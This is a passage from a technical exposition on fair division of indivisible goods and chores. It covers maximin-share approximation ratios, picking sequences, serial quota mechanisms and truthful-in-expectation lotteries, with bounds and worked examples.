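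- for three or more agents and α above 9/10, δ ≥ (10α − 9)/(10αn).

The last formula comes directly from the single lie. The agent expects at most 10 − ε/n from honesty and at least 10 from lying, so δ must be at least ε/(10n), and ε can be anything below 10 − 9/α. For some typical targets, the minimum values of δ are:

| Agents | Fraction of the MMS | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.1% |
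| 2 | 100% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5% |

A mechanism that gives two agents their full MMS must therefore sometimes let an agent gain more than 4 per cent by lying. Allowing gains of the size given by these bounds is necessary but may not be sufficient. The bounds are small for large groups, because the total shortfall in the proof is only ε and the agent who lies may bear no more than 1/n of it. The proof therefore does not rule out a mechanism for many agents that comes close to the full MMS while limiting the gain from lying to a fraction of order 1/n.

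## Dividing chores by rankings

Chores, such as housework shared by flatmates, are items that agents would rather have fewer of. Agent i has a cost c_i(e) ≥ 0 for each chore e, and her cost for a bundle is the sum of its chores' costs. The mechanism must assign every chore, since otherwise it could give every agent zero cost by assigning none. A consistent ranking still puts the best item first, so it never places a chore before another that costs the agent strictly less.

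For chores, the maximin share (MMS) is a cost. The agent imagines splitting the chores into n bundles and receiving the costliest one, so she makes that bundle as cheap as she can:

MMS_i = min over partitions (P_1, …, P_n) of max_j c_i(P_j).

An allocation has ratio α if no agent's bundle costs her more than α times her MMS. Ratios are usually above 1, and lower is better.

### Why rankings go further

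An agent who misses a few very valuable goods may get almost nothing compared with her MMS, and a ranking doesn't show whether she has such goods. A very costly chore is less of a problem, because it raises her MMS as well. Two facts hold for any costs:

- Her MMS is at least c_i(M)/n, because the costliest of n bundles costs at least the average.
- Her MMS is at least the cost of her costliest chore, because some bundle has to contain it.

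Any k chores therefore give her a disutility of at most k times her MMS, and all the chores together give her at most n times her MMS. So every allocation has a ratio of at most n, whereas with goods an agent may get none of her MMS.

Round-robin already achieves a ratio below 2. The worst case for an agent is that everyone has the same ranking, since the others then always take the chores she would most like to have. The agent who picks last in each round gets the costliest chore e_1, then at worst e_{n+1}, e_{2n+1} and so on down the list. Each chore after e_1 costs no more than the average of the n chores ending with it, so her total is at most

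c(e_1) + (c(M) − c(e_1))/n ≤ (2 − 1/n) · MMS.

With chores, each agent can take any one chore and 1/n of the rest without exceeding twice her MMS, and n such portions cover all the chores. With goods, the agents' possible needs add up to a multiple of H_n, which is more than there is to share.

### Better picking sequences for honest agents

Aziz, Li and Wu (2020), in *Approximate and Strategyproof Maximin Share Allocation of Chores with Ordinal Preferences*, lowered the ratio to 5/3 with another picking sequence. Suppose all agents have the same ranking, and list who gets each chore, starting with the costliest. The list repeats the pattern

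1, 2, …, n, n, n−1, …, ⌊n/2⌋+1.

The agents pick in the reverse of this order because whoever picks last gets the costliest chore. Agents in the second half of the numbering avoid the costliest chores, so they take an extra chore in each repetition.

For two agents, the pattern is 1, 2, 2. Agent 1 gets the costliest chore and then the cheapest of each three that follow. Her cost is at most c(e_1) + (c(M) − c(e_1))/3, which is at most 4/3 of her MMS. Agent 2 gets the two cheapest of every three chores, which cost at most 2/3 of the total and therefore at most 4/3 of her MMS.

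No method that uses only rankings can guarantee a ratio below 4/3 for two agents. Suppose both rank four chores identically. If one agent gets only the costliest chore, the other gets the remaining three. All four chores may cost this second agent 1 each, in which case her total cost is 3 and her MMS is 2. If the agent with the costliest chore also gets another, the four chores may cost her 3, 1, 1 and 1, in which case her total cost is at least 4 and her MMS is 3. For three agents, Aziz and colleagues prove that their ratio of 7/5 is also the best possible.

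Feige and Huang (2022), in *On picking sequences for chores*, reduced the general ratio to 8/5, and to below 1.543 with computer-assisted analysis. They use a third lower bound on the MMS. Two of an agent's n+1 costliest chores must share a bundle, so her MMS is at least the combined cost of the n-th and (n+1)-th. When rankings are identical, their sequences give agent i the i-th and (2n−i+1)-th costliest chores. Each agent then has a list of thresholds that prevent her from getting another costly chore too soon, much as deadlines for goods prevent an agent from waiting too long.

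Feige and Huang prove that no picking sequence has a ratio below 3/2 for large groups. This limit applies to every method that uses only rankings, because any allocation corresponds to a picking sequence when all rankings are the same.

An agent who always picks the remaining chore she dislikes least secures these guarantees whatever the others do, but she may gain by lying. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, agent 1 ranks four chores a, b, c, d, from least to most disliked, and agent 2 ranks them d, b, a, c. They take turns picking, starting with agent 1. If both pick honestly, agent 2 gets d and her most disliked chore, c. If she takes b first instead, agent 1 takes c next, and agent 2 gets b and d.

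### Choosing quotas for chores

Serial quota mechanisms remove this incentive for the same reason as with goods. Each agent takes the remaining chores it dislikes least instead of the remaining goods it likes most.

Later agents may be left with costly chores. Suppose an agent picks q chores and leaves L for the agents after her. Each chore she leaves costs her at least as much as any she took. However she splits all the chores into n bundles, one bundle contains at least ⌈L/n⌉ of those she left. Her MMS is therefore at least ⌈L/n⌉ times the average cost of her picks, and her ratio is at most q/⌈L/n⌉. This bound doesn't apply to the last agent, who leaves nothing, but her ratio is at most her quota q.

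To guarantee a whole-number ratio r, the organiser works backwards. The last agent gets a quota of r, and each earlier agent gets r · ⌈L/n⌉, where L is the total of the later quotas. With three agents and r = 2, the quotas from last to first are 2, 2 and 4, which covers eight chores. For example:

| Agent | Ranking, cheapest first | Quota | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h | 4 | a, b, c, d |
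| 2 | a, c, e, b, g, h, d, f | 2 | e, g |
| 3 | a, b, c, d, e, g, f, h | 2 | f, h |

Suppose the chores cost agent 2, in her ranked order, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Whatever she reports, chores e, f, g and h are left for her, and she has to take two of them. Her honest ranking gives her e and g, which cost 5 together, and every other pair of the four costs more. Ranking g before b would also be honest, since both cost 3, and would give her the same bundle.

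The ratio of 2 can occur for agent 3. If f and h cost her 6 each and the other six chores cost her 1 each, her MMS is 6, but her bundle costs 12.

The last agent gets one of the smallest quotas when dividing chores, whereas the best quotas for goods give her nearly everything. Going backwards through the order, each agent multiplies the number of chores covered by roughly 1 + r/n, where r is the ratio, so all n agents together multiply it by about e^r. The ratio therefore only has to grow like log(m/n) to cover m chores. Aziz and colleagues calculate that with many agents, a ratio of 2 covers about 3.67 chores per agent, 3 covers about 10.26 and 4 covers about 30.15. With 100 agents, this method guarantees a ratio of 3 for 1,000 chores, while the best quotas for 1,000 goods guarantee only 1/451 of the MMS.

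Aziz and colleagues also show that no other quotas improve on log(m/n) by more than a constant factor, unless the number of chores is exponential in the number of agents. In that case, giving everything to one agent, which has a ratio of at most n, may be better.

### Swapping bundles with two agents

For two agents, a truthful mechanism for goods can be turned into a truthful mechanism for chores. In *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) run the goods mechanism as if costs were values, then swap the two bundles. Each agent's cost is then her total cost for all the chores minus her cost for the bundle the mechanism first assigned her. Reporting truthfully maximizes the amount subtracted, so it minimizes her final cost.

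The MMS for goods and the MMS for chores add up to the total, because the worse half of a split for goods is the better half for chores. Li and colleagues use this to show that a mechanism guaranteeing α times the MMS for goods can be turned into one with a ratio of at most 2 − α for chores. The unit-quota mechanism becomes one in which agent 1 rejects the chore she finds worst and does all the others. Its ratio is 2 − 1/⌊m/2⌋, and no deterministic truthful mechanism for two agents does better. With many chores, this guarantee is barely better than that of giving one agent everything, which has a ratio of at most 2.

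### A lottery that is fair on average

Aziz and colleagues also give a lottery that uses only rankings and is truthful in expectation (TIE). It has two phases:

1. Each agent marks her K costliest chores, where K is about n√(log n). The organiser assigns every chore to a random agent but takes back any chore that its recipient has marked.
2. The organiser shuffles the returned chores and deals them out evenly.

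When an agent marks a chore of cost c, her expected cost falls by c/n in the first phase and rises by c/n² in the second, because she may get the chore back. The net saving grows with c, so she saves most by marking the chores with the highest true cost to her.

This lottery guarantees a ratio of order √(log n) only on average, where the average is taken over the highest ratio of any agent in each draw. In the proof, everyone's ratio stays within about 9√(log n) with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For 100 agents, this bound is about 23. In the remaining draws, the ratio can be as high as n. For instance, one agent could receive every chore she did not mark.

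### A constant ratio in every outcome

*Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, September 2026) gives the first TIE mechanisms with a constant MMS ratio in every outcome. The simplest applies Bu and Tao's lottery for the uniform table to chores, so each agent gets one chore from each block of n in her ranking. For goods, this table cannot guarantee more than 1/n of the MMS, but for chores the round-robin calculation gives a ratio of 2 − 1/n.

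A second mechanism lets each agent nominate her k costliest chores. The organiser chooses n−k agents at random, who receive none of the chores they nominated and one from each block of n−k among the rest. The other k agents get one leftover chore each. Suppose there are three agents and five chores, k is 1, and the draw leaves agent 3 with a single chore. Agent 1 nominates a and has the blocks {b, c} and {d, e}, while agent 2 nominates b and has the blocks {a, c} and {d, e}. One possible pair of equally likely outcomes is:

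| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, d | c, e | a |
| 2 | c, e | a, d | b |

An agent's chance of getting a chore starts at 1/n, or at 0 if she nominated it, and rises by 1/(n(n−1)) for each other agent who nominated it. Her own report affects only the starting value, so she does best by nominating the chores she dislikes most.

For k below n/2, the ratio is 2 − 1/(n−k). The best choice of k gives 3/2 for three agents and 11/6 for ten. A larger k would leave too few agents to do most of the chores. The whole mechanism, including the choice of outcomes, requires only rankings.

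To keep the approximation ratio clearly below 2 for large groups, Lin and colleagues return to the uniform table but use the reported costs to choose outcomes. After rounding, an agent's cost is at most her expected cost plus the cost of the most costly chore she might receive. These two amounts can both be close to her MMS only if she has a few very costly chores.

In one example with 100 agents, one chore costs an agent 1 and the other 9,900 cost her 0.01 each, so her MMS is 1. Rounding the uniform table directly guarantees only that her cost is at most about 1.99 times her MMS. The organiser instead tosses a coin to choose between two tables. One doubles her chance of getting each of her 25 costliest chores and halves her chance of getting each of the others, which limits the ratio to about 1.52. The other table rules out those 25 chores and raises her chance of getting each of the others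 by half, which limits the ratio to about 1.49. Averaged over the toss, her chance of getting each chore is still 1/100.

Other agents have to offset these changes. Agents with a few very burdensome chores can offset one another's changes in pairs or threes, and if there is only one such agent, everyone else shares the adjustment. This gives a ratio of 1.97 for 19 or more agents, and the nomination mechanism covers cases with fewer agents. Lin and colleagues report that a more complicated grouping lowers the ratio to 15/8, but they present only the simpler proof.

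The uniform table cannot achieve a ratio below 3/2. Suppose there are n agents and n+1 chores. Chore a costs agent 1 1 unit, and the others cost her 1/2 each. For everyone else, a and one other chore cost 1/2 each, and the remaining n−1 cost 1 each. Every agent's MMS is 1. The uniform table gives agent 1 chore a with probability 1/n. When it does, either she also gets another chore or the other n−1 agents have to share n chores. In both cases someone bears a cost of at least 3/2.

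For two agents, Lin and colleagues achieve a ratio of 4/3 with a table that depends only on which chore each agent ranks last. If the agents rank different chores last, each gets the chore the other ranked last. The organiser then uses the costs to split the remaining chores into two bundles and tosses a coin to decide who gets which. If both agents rank the same chore last, the organiser splits all the chores this way. Swapping the bundles in the coin-toss mechanism for goods gives the same ratio, since 2 − 2/3 = 4/3.

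### Limits for truthful mechanisms, and the comparison with goods

Lin and colleagues prove that no TIE mechanism has a ratio below 4/3 for two agents, 8/7 for three, 12/11 for four or 13/12 for five or more, even if it uses full costs instead of only rankings. In the proof of the 13/12 bound, the chores cost each of the n agents slightly more than 11n in total, so some agent expects to bear more than 11. If she overstates the cost of four particular chores, any mechanism with a ratio below 13/12 has to give her a bundle that really costs her at most 11, so she gains by lying.

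The table compares the best general guarantees with the proved limits for large groups.

| | Goods: guarantee | Goods: limit | Chores: ratio | Chores: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents, rankings only | 1/(H_n+1) | 1/H_n | 8/5 | 3/2 |
| TIE, rankings only | 1/(H_{n−1}+2) | 1/H_n | 2 − 1/⌈(n+1)/2⌉ | 3/2 |
| TIE, full values or costs | 1/6 | 9/10 | 15/8 | 13/12 |

The difference between goods and chores in the first two rows is proved. With rankings alone, even a truthful mechanism can guarantee a constant ratio for chores, while for goods the guaranteed fraction must fall towards zero as the number of agents grows. The differences between the uniform tables and between the serial quota mechanisms are also proved. But the logarithmic limit for chores applies only to serial quota mechanisms, so another deterministic truthful mechanism might do better with three or more agents.

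When the organiser knows the full values or costs, the gap between the best guarantee and the proved limit is still wide for both goods and chores, so the third row doesn't show that chores are easier in that setting. The fraction for goods and the ratio for chores also measure different things, since a ratio of 2 is a weak guarantee for two agents but a strong one for a hundred.

It is also unproved that truthfulness makes chores harder to divide fairly in large groups. Ma and colleagues give 13/11 as the best general ratio for known costs, which is higher than the 13/12 lower bound for truthful mechanisms. Truthfulness does make fair division harder for two agents, because cut-and-choose achieves a ratio of 1 when agents are honest and no truthful mechanism can go below 4/3.
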